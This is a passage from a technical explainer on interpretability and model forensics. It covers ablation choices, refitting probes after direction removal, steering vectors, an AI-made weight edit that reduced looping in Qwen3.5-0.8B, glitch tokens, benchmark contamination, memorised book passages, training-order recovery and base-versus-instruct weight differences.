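Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A study that uses only one of these tests can therefore miss both heads.

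A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. They recommend comparing any circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and checking that breaking the circuit damages the target behaviour more than other behaviours.

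### Three ways to remove a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution without using a matched prompt, and the result depends on what value replaces that contribution. Suppose one number in a head's output is about 11 for French text and 9 for English text. Zero ablation sets it to 0. This may change the model's output a lot, but mostly because later blocks are adapted to a number near 10, not because the information about language is gone. Mean ablation sets the number to the average, 10, which removes the information about language and keeps the constant part.

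Resampling replaces the number with its value on another, randomly chosen prompt. The model does produce this value, whereas it may never produce the mean. For example, a number that is always +1 or −1 can have a mean of 0. But resampling can also introduce false information, such as passing later blocks a signal that a French text is English, so the result needs to be averaged over many draws. Mean ablation or resampling is usually better than zero ablation for studying what information a component carries.

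The measured damage also depends on the scale. If accuracy on a yes-or-no test falls from 90% to 50%, the necessity score in Barez and colleagues' framework, calculated from accuracy, is 1 − 50/90, or 44%. But guessing would also give 50%, so the model has lost all its ability on this test. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a loss of 100%.

Even a well-chosen ablation can miss an important component because other components compensate. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head adds 1. When the researcher removes the earlier head, the later one adds 3 instead of 1. The total falls by only 1, so the earlier head looks unimportant. If the researcher also holds the later head's output at its value from the normal run, the total falls by the full 3. Removing both heads can also expose the compensation.

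Conversely, something unimportant can look important because removing it makes the model fail. Later blocks learned to process states that occur in ordinary text, and an intervention can create a state unlike any of them. The model may then give wrong answers only because it can't handle that state. Testing the altered model on unrelated text helps, because damage there suggests a general breakdown.

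### Refitting the probe

A popular way to check a probe is to remove the direction it found. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the intervention is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the size of the drop in accuracy after an intervention doesn't show whether the model needs a property, because the property is usually still there. Researchers often treat a large drop as evidence that the model needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

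Removing the direction a probe uses can leave the same information elsewhere in the state. Suppose the model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered states reads y perfectly from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. Either way, the experiment hasn't tested what the model does without y, because the second copy is still there.

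Jiang tested this on small networks of several designs, including transformers, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones, combining a series of rearrangements of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of 60 trained networks, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On the bracket task, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy, although the new probe still scored 100%.

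To remove more of the property, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, an older method that fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats on what remains until new probes do no better than chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. The code then removes all these directions together while the model runs. As a control, it removes the same number of random directions.

On the odd-or-even and rearrangement tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated 78% to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. The single-direction results alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model didn't use the property.

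On the bracket task, the method chose 100 directions, the maximum allowed, in networks whose states have only 128 numbers. Removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's accuracy by 59%. The comparison between chosen and random directions is much clearer at 32, where removing the chosen ones reduced accuracy by 83% and removing random ones reduced it by 4%.

Even the larger removal doesn't always show whether a network needs the property. One design, the LSTM, lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task, but a new probe could still read the right answer 86% of the time. By Jiang's own argument, this drop shows that the network depends on something in the removed directions, but not what happens when the property is unavailable. In one run of another design, Mamba, removing 23 directions reduced new probes to chance, yet the network still solved the task. It may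 have kept the property in a form that no linear probe can read.

Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Removing 256 of their 768 directions reduced above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 71% and 89%, compared with about 2% and 1% for random directions. But across the tests on pretrained models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. States in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so removing a property completely would probably be even harder. However, training a new probe after the ablation takes little compute at any model size, and anyone who reports ablating a probe's direction should do it.

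Two coding mistakes can spoil these experiments. One is fitting the probe to one version of the state and altering another, for example by reading the state after the final normalisation but changing it before. The other comes from rescaling each number in the state before fitting the probe. Once the software converts the probe's direction back to the original scale, that direction can point along numbers that hardly vary, so removing it does almost nothing. Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions.

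### Steering with a difference of means

Steering adds a vector instead of removing one. To make a model's writing more positive, a researcher could collect 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable film reviews, matched for subject and length, and record the hidden states at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average state for favourable reviews − average state for unfavourable reviews

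h ← h + αv

The model then continues a neutral prompt, such as "The film was", while the hook adds αv at each token. α sets the strength, and a negative α should make the text more negative. If the reviews also differ in some other way, such as the number of exclamation marks, v will include that difference. Prompts about restaurants or hotels help show whether the vector changes sentiment in general.

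A probe's weights are a poor substitute for this vector, since a probe can give weight to some numbers only because they cancel out noise in others. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the two for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the averages, and they changed more when the training questions changed.

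Researchers can also build a steering vector without example texts. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) derived vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few words related to the desired behaviour, using a ready-made Jacobian lens. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as answering in capital letters, but were unreliable for behaviours that a few words can't describe.

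The most common mistake in steering is adding too large a vector. If a typical state has length 80 and v has length 12, then α = 1 is a moderate change, while α = 10 adds a vector longer than the state. The text may then become repetitive or meaningless, and a program that counts positive words might still give "great great great" a high score. A fair report includes results at several steering strengths and measures the quality of the text as well as its sentiment. Reading whole answers also helps, because a vector can change only their openings, as Kazei's refusal vector often did.

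A vector can have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to produce such effects, so ordinary differences of means may behave more simply. Still, a vector that makes text more positive at one strength may have a different effect at another.

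Any steering result also needs a control, because adding a vector in an arbitrary direction can change a model's answers. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, or preferably several. A stricter one is the difference of means computed after shuffling the labels on the reviews, scaled to the same length. Because this vector comes from the same states as the real one, it is more likely than a random vector to point along directions in which the model's states normally vary.

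### Moving a chain of thought into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas combined patching and steering to study chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They used the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, common sense and other areas. Each question had two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for only the answer.

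The researchers saved the hidden state at every token of the written reasoning. They then copied each one into the last position of the direct prompt, at the same layer, and had the model answer. Llama received an average of 185 patches per question at each layer they tested. The correct answer followed from 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's. The paper calls these states "recovering" and the others "failed".

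For each question, they averaged the recovering states (c⁺) and the failed states (c⁻) and computed a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Finally, they ran the direct prompt again and turned its last hidden state to point along d, without changing the state's length. They did this once per question, before the model generated anything, at layer 29 of Llama and layer 25 of Qwen. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

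| Prompt or intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46 | 52 |
| Chain of thought | 69 | 77 |
| Direct prompt, turned towards d | 85 | 86 |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the average recovering state | 80 | 82 |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the average failed state | 9 | 16 |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the task's average direction | 46 | 50 |

The models scored higher with the question's own direction than with written reasoning, and they generated about 19 tokens per question instead of 197 or 245. The average failed state is a stricter control than a random vector because it comes from the same text and layer. Since decoding was greedy and nothing else changed, the altered state caused the new answers.

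It is much less clear that the models could have found these answers themselves. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the answer key to sort the states, so the direction may simply carry the correct answer. The failed states support this suspicion. Guessing would get about 50% on a true-or-false task, but turning Llama's state towards the average failed state gave 7%. This suggests that the failed state usually carried the wrong answer rather than merely lacking the right one, although some responses may just have been unreadable.

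When the last position is changed in a late layer, few blocks remain, so the change acts mostly through the first token that the model generates. That token may be the answer to a multiple-choice question or the start of a calculation in an arithmetic problem. Asked how much money someone has after receiving a gift, Llama answered 121 to the direct prompt, but with the direction applied it wrote a short sum and correctly reached $71. The intervention may have worked here by getting Llama to show its working despite an instruction not to. Forcing the same first token without changing the hidden state would test this explanation.

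The task averages are consistent with the same explanation. They raised accuracy by more than ten points on only two tasks, both arithmetic, where a general tendency to write out the steps would help. Llama's score rose from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic. On the other tasks, averaging over questions with different answers would cancel out any information about a particular answer.

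Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that their method needs the answer key. When they tried to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of that prompt. The 85% therefore measures how much a well-chosen state can change the results, not a score that Llama could reach on new questions.

The study also gives an example of too much intervention. When the researchers turned the state fully towards the average recovering state at every generated token instead of once, accuracy fell to 6% for both models and the answers ran almost to the length limit.

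### An edit to 0.016% of the weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports a case on the border between steering a model and modifying it. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

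The main problem was repetition. In thinking mode, the original model often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, 93.0% of its runs reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 33.1% after the edit. (Only 7.0% of the original runs finished, which is less than the 7.9% score, so the grader apparently found a few correct answers in unfinished text.)

Barry (2026) explains the edit step by step in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one reasoning productively and one looping in each pair. It ran them through the model, took the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of text, and scaled it to length 1. The resulting "loop direction", u, is an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

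Astra then used u to change the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of columns, one for each neuron, and some columns point partly along u. For 64 columns in each layer, Astra made the change

w ← w − 6(u · w)u

Subtracting the component along u once would remove it. Subtracting it six times reverses it and makes it five times as strong, so neurons that used to push the model towards looping now push it away from looping. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the 2 × 64 columns contain 131,072 numbers in total.

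Astra found these settings by trial and error on training problems. The original model solved about 9% of them. Removing u from every column in the two layers raised this to 33%, and the final choice of columns and strength raised it to 55%. An edit with a random direction gave 12.5%, so the gain didn't come from simply disturbing these layers.

By the grades of intervention used so far, this is a modified model, because the file on disk is different. But the same calculation can run with the original file. For MLP activations a, the edit changes the output from Wa to

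Wa + (v · a)u

where v contains one number for each edited column. A hook can add the second term during a run. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, therefore describe the edit as activation steering whose strength depends on the current input.

### What the critics dispute

Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the announcement mixes two kinds of experiment. In some experiments, Astra recognised what a tiny network does from its raw numbers, without tools, but it wrote Python programs to fix Qwen. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also treats these as separate abilities.

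Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could have done the same work, and that Qwen had a problem with loops rather than a lack of mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues similarly describe Astra's method as a clever use of known steering techniques. They found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better steering direction than Qwen's own output.

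*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. Barry's account suggests this was true of much of Astra's work. Astra found u in 15 minutes but spent about 8 hours choosing the columns and strengths. Barry replaced that search with a standard optimisation method that takes a few minutes and changes an eighth as many weights. Barry also tried a direction obtained without any language model's judgement, by using a simple program to find repetition in Qwen's own text. The scores are percentages.

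| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Barry's method, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Barry's method, direction from repetition | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

These objections are mostly about how much credit Astra deserves. None is about whether the edit works, and Barry's reproduction is strong evidence that it does. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the original team for releasing complete logs, which made this kind of checking much easier.

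### What the low score had measured

The original 7.9% correctly measured how Qwen3.5-0.8B performed under those settings, but it was a very poor measure of the mathematics the model could do. The edit contained no mathematical knowledge. Barry notes that Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. This result and the large gain on IFEval, the instruction-following test, also suggest that the edit removes an obstacle rather than adding ability.

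An unmodified model's score can depend heavily on whether it finishes its answers within the length limit. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that an independent audit recovered much of the performance by changing only the settings. In this case, the share of answers that reached the length limit showed the problem more clearly than the score did.

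The length limit can also change which intervention scores best. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to choose between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights, then trained them on the model's own correct answers to training problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's full-strength edits about 46%.

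Syed's training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU, so the problem could be fixed quickly even with gradients. Choosing the right weights mattered, since training 1,398 randomly chosen ones gave only 16.3%. But some of Syed's edits amounted to steering. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model's residual stream was as accurate as an edit limited to three of its channels.

### The cause of an output and the cause of a mechanism

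Stopping a loop by pushing against a direction doesn't prove that the direction started the loop. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* found that the push from Astra's edit was about two to four times larger inside loops than elsewhere in the same runs. The edited neurons may help keep a loop going, or they may become active because the text is already repeating. The comparison covers only four loops and one control, and TabbyML labels it "correlation, not proof".

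Syed's results are another reason not to assume that a problem begins in the layers where an edit relieves it. Astra changed layers 15 and 19, while Syed's edits were concentrated in the first three layers, and both reduced the looping. Combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's at half strength raised the MATH-500 score to 62.2%, about 10 points above the score with Astra's edit alone.

A researcher could look for what starts a loop by patching states from a run that finishes into one that is about to repeat itself, and vice versa. This could identify the components that cause a particular output, but it would not explain why training produced them, because more than one training history could lead to the same final weights. The loops might come from the larger models whose answers Qwen learned from, from the way training rewarded long reasoning, or from something else.

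The same limit applies to an ablation with a clear result. If removing an attention head stops Qwen3-1.7B from naming capitals, the finished model needs that head for the task. A model that lacked the head from the start of training might have learned to name capitals another way.

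## What the finished model reveals about its training

A model's final weights keep some traces of its training, but not enough to reconstruct the whole process. Researchers have used these traces to find tokens that almost never appeared in a model's training data, test questions it had memorised, the order in which it was trained on its data, and the changes that post-training made. Each method needs something besides the weights, such as a set of questions that are certainly new to the model, and outsiders can't always get this for Qwen and Llama models.

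### Tokens the model rarely saw

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller collection of text than the model later trains on. The standard algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text can therefore get its own token even if it hardly occurs in the model's training data. The model has an embedding for that token but has learned little about it. Such "glitch tokens", of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known, can make a model produce garbled or unrelated answers.

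*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find these tokens from the weights. Llama 3 8B has separate matrices for input and output, and a token's row in the input matrix gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the training text. Weight decay normally shrinks every row slightly at each training step, so the row of a token that never occurs only shrinks, and its length ends up close to zero.

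The output matrix behaves differently, because the softmax gives every token some probability at every step. If the last hidden state is h and the learning rate is η, one step of plain gradient descent changes the output row wᵢ by

−η(pᵢ − yᵢ)h

where pᵢ is the probability of token i, and yᵢ is 1 if that token was the correct one and 0 if it wasn't. For a token that is never correct, every step pushes the row away from h. Other unseen tokens get pushed away from the same hidden states, so their rows end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that are certainly unused, call the result u, and compute

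distanceᵢ = 1 − (wᵢ · u) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

for each token. A small distance suggests that the model rarely saw it. This cosine indicator is the one to use when a model has a single matrix for input and output, as Qwen3-1.7B does. The 267 spare rows in that matrix are a convenient choice for u.

Neither indicator has an obvious cut-off, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and ask the model to repeat each one. They confirm a token if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. In Llama 3 8B, this test confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates, or about 0.4% of the vocabulary.

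Checking the indicators required knowing how often each token appeared in a model's training data, and those counts could be obtained for OLMo v1.7 7B. Both indicators closely followed the true counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Testing the 2% shortlist confirmed 175 tokens, and testing all 49,575 suitable tokens confirmed only 16 more, for a total of 191.

The number of confirmed tokens mostly reflects how much the tokenizer's training text differed from the model's. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, the same dataset its tokenizer was built from, and a 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model had only 14 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 7B uses a tokenizer from the same source but was trained on different data, and it had more than ten times as many. Llama 3 and Qwen both extend an OpenAI tokenizer, and Qwen1.5 32B had 2,450 confirmed tokens.

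When a model's training data is public, researchers can sometimes find out where an odd token came from. The code model StarCoder2 has several long tokens made of run-together Latin filler text, and Land and Bartolo traced them to one document about variable names in Java. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for "krvldkf", one of the tokens they confirmed in Llama 3 8B.

The norm indicator also depends on how the developer applied weight decay, and developers often document this poorly. The first OLMo model had no weight decay on its embeddings, so the input rows of unseen tokens didn't shrink. Pythia's training code applied decay only to the rows in use at each training step. The rows of its unseen tokens are short but not near zero.

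Later work has added other ways to search. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchMiner, which uses gradients to search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, so it doesn't rely on a pattern in the embeddings. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabulary by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at least one of these tasks on 22,026 tokens (17.17%), and Qwen3.8-27B did on 29,451 (11.86%).

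The Llama figure is about 40 times the 2024 figure, but the two measure different things. A model can fail to count the letters in a token that appeared millions of times in its training data, so most of the 22,026 tokens are probably not rare there.

A rare token doesn't imply rare text either. In Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer, "Infrastructure" is one token, and the merge rules build it from "rastructure", which Tang and colleagues list as a glitch token. The training data may mention infrastructure often and still almost never contain "rastructure" as a separate token.

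Their repair supports this. It replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the model. Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85.10% of the failing tokens. In one example, a model took "fortawesome" to be a game about building forts. When the name was split into smaller tokens, the model correctly described an icon library, so it had learned about the library but not under the original token.

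The output matrix may also show which words a model saw unusually often. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* breaks the matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B into its strongest directions and finds groups of ethically questionable words among them. It suggests that these words were over-represented in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Alibaba has published no token counts, so outsiders can't check it the way Land and Bartolo checked their indicators on OLMo.

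### Finishing a truncated test question

A model that has memorised a test question may be able to finish it from the first few words. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by cutting off mathematics problems partway through and having base models continue the text with greedy decoding. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word. The question asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and the model gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the prompt points to the number 2²⁴. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same prompt, wrote a different question.

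The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing its first 60%.

| Model | MATH-500 (500 questions) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns are the control, because those questions came out after the models did. Without them, a high completion rate might only mean that mathematics problems have predictable endings. Some do, since all three models completed 4% or 5% of LiveMathBench when they saw 80% of each question. But predictable endings can't explain a completion rate of 54.6% on MATH-500, where much less of each question was shown.

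LiveMathBench could still differ from MATH-500 in style or difficulty. The two AIME tests are more closely matched because they come from the same contest one year apart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 older questions and none of the newer ones. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.024 by Fisher's exact test). The result is consistent with those from the larger tests, but the AIME tests are too small to be conclusive alone.

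Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very strong evidence that the training data contained many of these problems, probably with solutions. It doesn't establish whether they came from ordinary web pages or a deliberately added dataset. It also doesn't show how much of the model's normal score depends on memory, because the model may be able to solve some memorised problems anyway. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, so MATH-500 is a poor choice for measuring mathematical ability in either family.

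Wu and colleagues also used this finding to explain why reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards improved Qwen's scores. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but gave no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards did help. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding of contamination. Much of the gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it already got without a chat template, so part of what it learned was the format. Long arithmetic expressions also differ from contest problems in ways other than being new.

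### Passages from books

The same idea works for books, using probabilities instead of generated text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated p, the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They then moved 10 characters along and repeated the calculation, continuing to the end of the book. A passage counts as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold requires an average (geometric mean) probability of about 87% per token, since 0.871⁵⁰ is about 0.001.

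Two controls support the threshold. Microsoft didn't train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and in one Books3 title it could reproduce only widely quoted passages, such as lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The team also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold.

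Memorisation varied widely between books. With a stricter threshold of 1%, passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered 90.9% of the first *Harry Potter* book but only 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 8B memorised much less than the 70B model. An average across books would obscure these differences, because only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable even from the 70B model.

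Alibaba hasn't said whether it trained Qwen 2.5 on these books. But the model gave high probabilities to passages unique to some of them, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conclude that its training data very likely included at least parts of those books. This doesn't show that Alibaba used Books3, because the text could have come from other copies online.

A failure to extract a book is much weaker evidence. EleutherAI trained Pythia 12B on Books3, which includes *Harry Potter*, yet extracted passages covered only 0.4% of the book. Someone who didn't know the training data might wrongly conclude that it excluded the book. This mistake is more likely with small models, which generally memorise less.

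### Looking for familiarity in hidden states

A model might also process familiar text differently without being able to recite it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, August 2026) tested this by training linear probes to distinguish suspected training items from items that were not in the model's training data. The probes read the hidden state before the answer, because a state after the answer could show whether the model can solve the problem rather than whether the problem was in its training data.

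The two sets have to be exchangeable, meaning that without contamination nobody could use their text to tell them apart. The popular test set WikiMIA fails this requirement because it separates Wikipedia text by date. A classifier without access to the model was about 86% accurate on it, so a probe could score well there without detecting any memory of the training text. Braun's procedure returns no verdict in such cases.

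Subtracting the text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can still falsely indicate contamination. In simulations without contamination, the false alarm rate was 3% when the classifier had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. The extra features made the classifier less accurate, which increased the difference.

Braun instead looked at how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer. Surface differences between texts also produce a pattern across layers, so Braun estimated that pattern by splitting the unseen items into two groups, then subtracted it. Braun then repeated the test with shuffled labels to see what chance would produce.

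The most informative test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had randomly selected questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and added 7 or 50 copies of each to the training data. Because the selection was random, the remaining questions were a nearly ideal reference set, and a classifier that saw only the text of the questions did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

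One of four comparisons, for the questions with 7 copies, gave p = 0.0075. The questions with 50 copies showed no significant effect, although memorization should be stronger with more copies. The estimated surface pattern also varied a lot with how the reference items happened to be split. Including that uncertainty raised p to 0.0745, so the test detected no memorization. It also detected none in four comparisons of training and validation text from the Pile, using two small Pythia models.

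This result comes from one contaminated benchmark, and another kind of probe might do better. For now, having the model complete truncated questions is a much better way to look for contamination in a Qwen or Llama model.

### Recovering the order of the data

Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text they saw later in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this to test whether one model derives from another. They took random sequences from the original model's training data, measured their log-likelihoods under the model in question, and calculated

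ρ = Spearman correlation(log-likelihood of each sequence, its position in training)

A Spearman correlation uses ranks to measure how consistently sequences that came later in a training run have higher likelihood. If the developer shuffled the data and the model has no connection to that training run, the expected correlation is zero. Subtracting each sequence's log-likelihood under an unrelated model makes the test more sensitive, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

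The correlations for Pythia and OLMo models were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Such small values become convincing only with a very large sample. The test statistic is

t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.01, the test statistic is about 1 for 10,000 sequences, which could easily be chance, and about 10 for a million, which chance would almost never produce. Even then, position in training explains only ρ², or 0.01%, of the variation in ranks. The test can show that a model came from a particular training run, but not when the model saw any one document.

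The order of an OLMo model's first pass through the data was still detectable after it had trained on another 544 billion tokens. The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training dynamics. EleutherAI describes the model as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its likelihoods followed the order of the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

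Nobody outside Alibaba or Meta can run this test on the pretraining of Qwen or Llama, because the formula requires each sequence's position and the companies publish neither the data nor its order. Publication dates can't substitute for that order, because developers don't assign them at random and older events usually have more written about them, which would also affect the likelihoods. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could release the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

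### Early and late facts in Llama-3.2-1B

Hidden states can also contain information about training order, at least when the order is simple. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each on facts about different famous people. They replaced the names with made-up aliases so that the model couldn't use information about these people from earlier training. Linear probes classified people as belonging to the first or last stage with about 90% accuracy, including people who weren't in the probes' training data.

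Probe accuracy fell to 50% when the team mixed all the facts together from the start, used a model without the fine-tuning, or shuffled the labels. The signal therefore came from the order of the training stages. The same signal appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The signal reflects more than when the model was trained on a fact. Training again on an earlier stage moved its facts to the "recent" end, and training on one stage for 15 passes instead of 5 moved its facts further in that direction. After 30 more passes through all the facts in mixed order, the probes were still about 63% accurate, although the model had seen every fact equally recently.

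Krasheninnikov and colleagues created this order themselves, so they had correct labels for training the probes. The study doesn't recover the order of the data Meta used to pretrain Llama. In pretraining, a fact may appear thousands of times at different points, and a probe that seems to separate early from late facts might be separating rare from common ones. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning might one day help reveal pretraining order, but they didn't test this.

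### Subtracting the base model from the instruct model

When a developer releases both a base and an instruct model, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, did this for OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each matrix they computed

ΔW = W_instruct − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts ordered from strongest to weakest. Each part responds to inputs along a direction v and adds to the output along a direction u, with strength σ. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 strongest output directions from two matrices, the last one in the attention step and the last in the MLP.

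To interpret the directions, they ran a million chat transcripts through each instruct model. For each direction, they collected the ten transcripts that matched it most and the ten that matched it least, and had GPT-5.1 summarise them in at most ten words. The table gives the share of summaries that contained certain words.

| Word in the summary | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
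| refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| math or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The emoji result matched Qwen's behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But OLMo used emojis much more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour. This check also compared only the instruct models. Running the same prompts on each base model would better test whether post-training caused the difference.

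OLMo's published post-training data allowed a more direct check. About 0.1% of a sample concerned Midjourney, which confirmed a surprising finding from the weights. However, the number of directions for a topic was a poor measure of its share of the data. Poetry made up about 1% of the sample but had three directions, the same number as Midjourney. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% and had none. The method can therefore suggest topics in the unpublished post-training data of Qwen or Llama, but it can't estimate their proportions or rule a topic out.

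It also misses any behaviour that doesn't occur in the transcripts, and it needs the actual base model that training started from. Qwen3 32B has no public base version, so the subtraction is impossible for that model.

### Swapping the later layers

Weight differences don't show how the changes in different layers work together. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, studied this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other. Both models start from the same prompt and generate text until they first choose different tokens. At that point, Zhou measures

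Y = logit of the instruct model's token − logit of the base model's token

for all four combinations of early and late layers. Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruct model's gives two effects, one with the base model's early layers (Δ_B) and one with the instruct model's (Δ_D). The difference between them,

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

shows how much the late change depends on the early one. If C is near zero, the late layers have much the same effect with either set of early layers.

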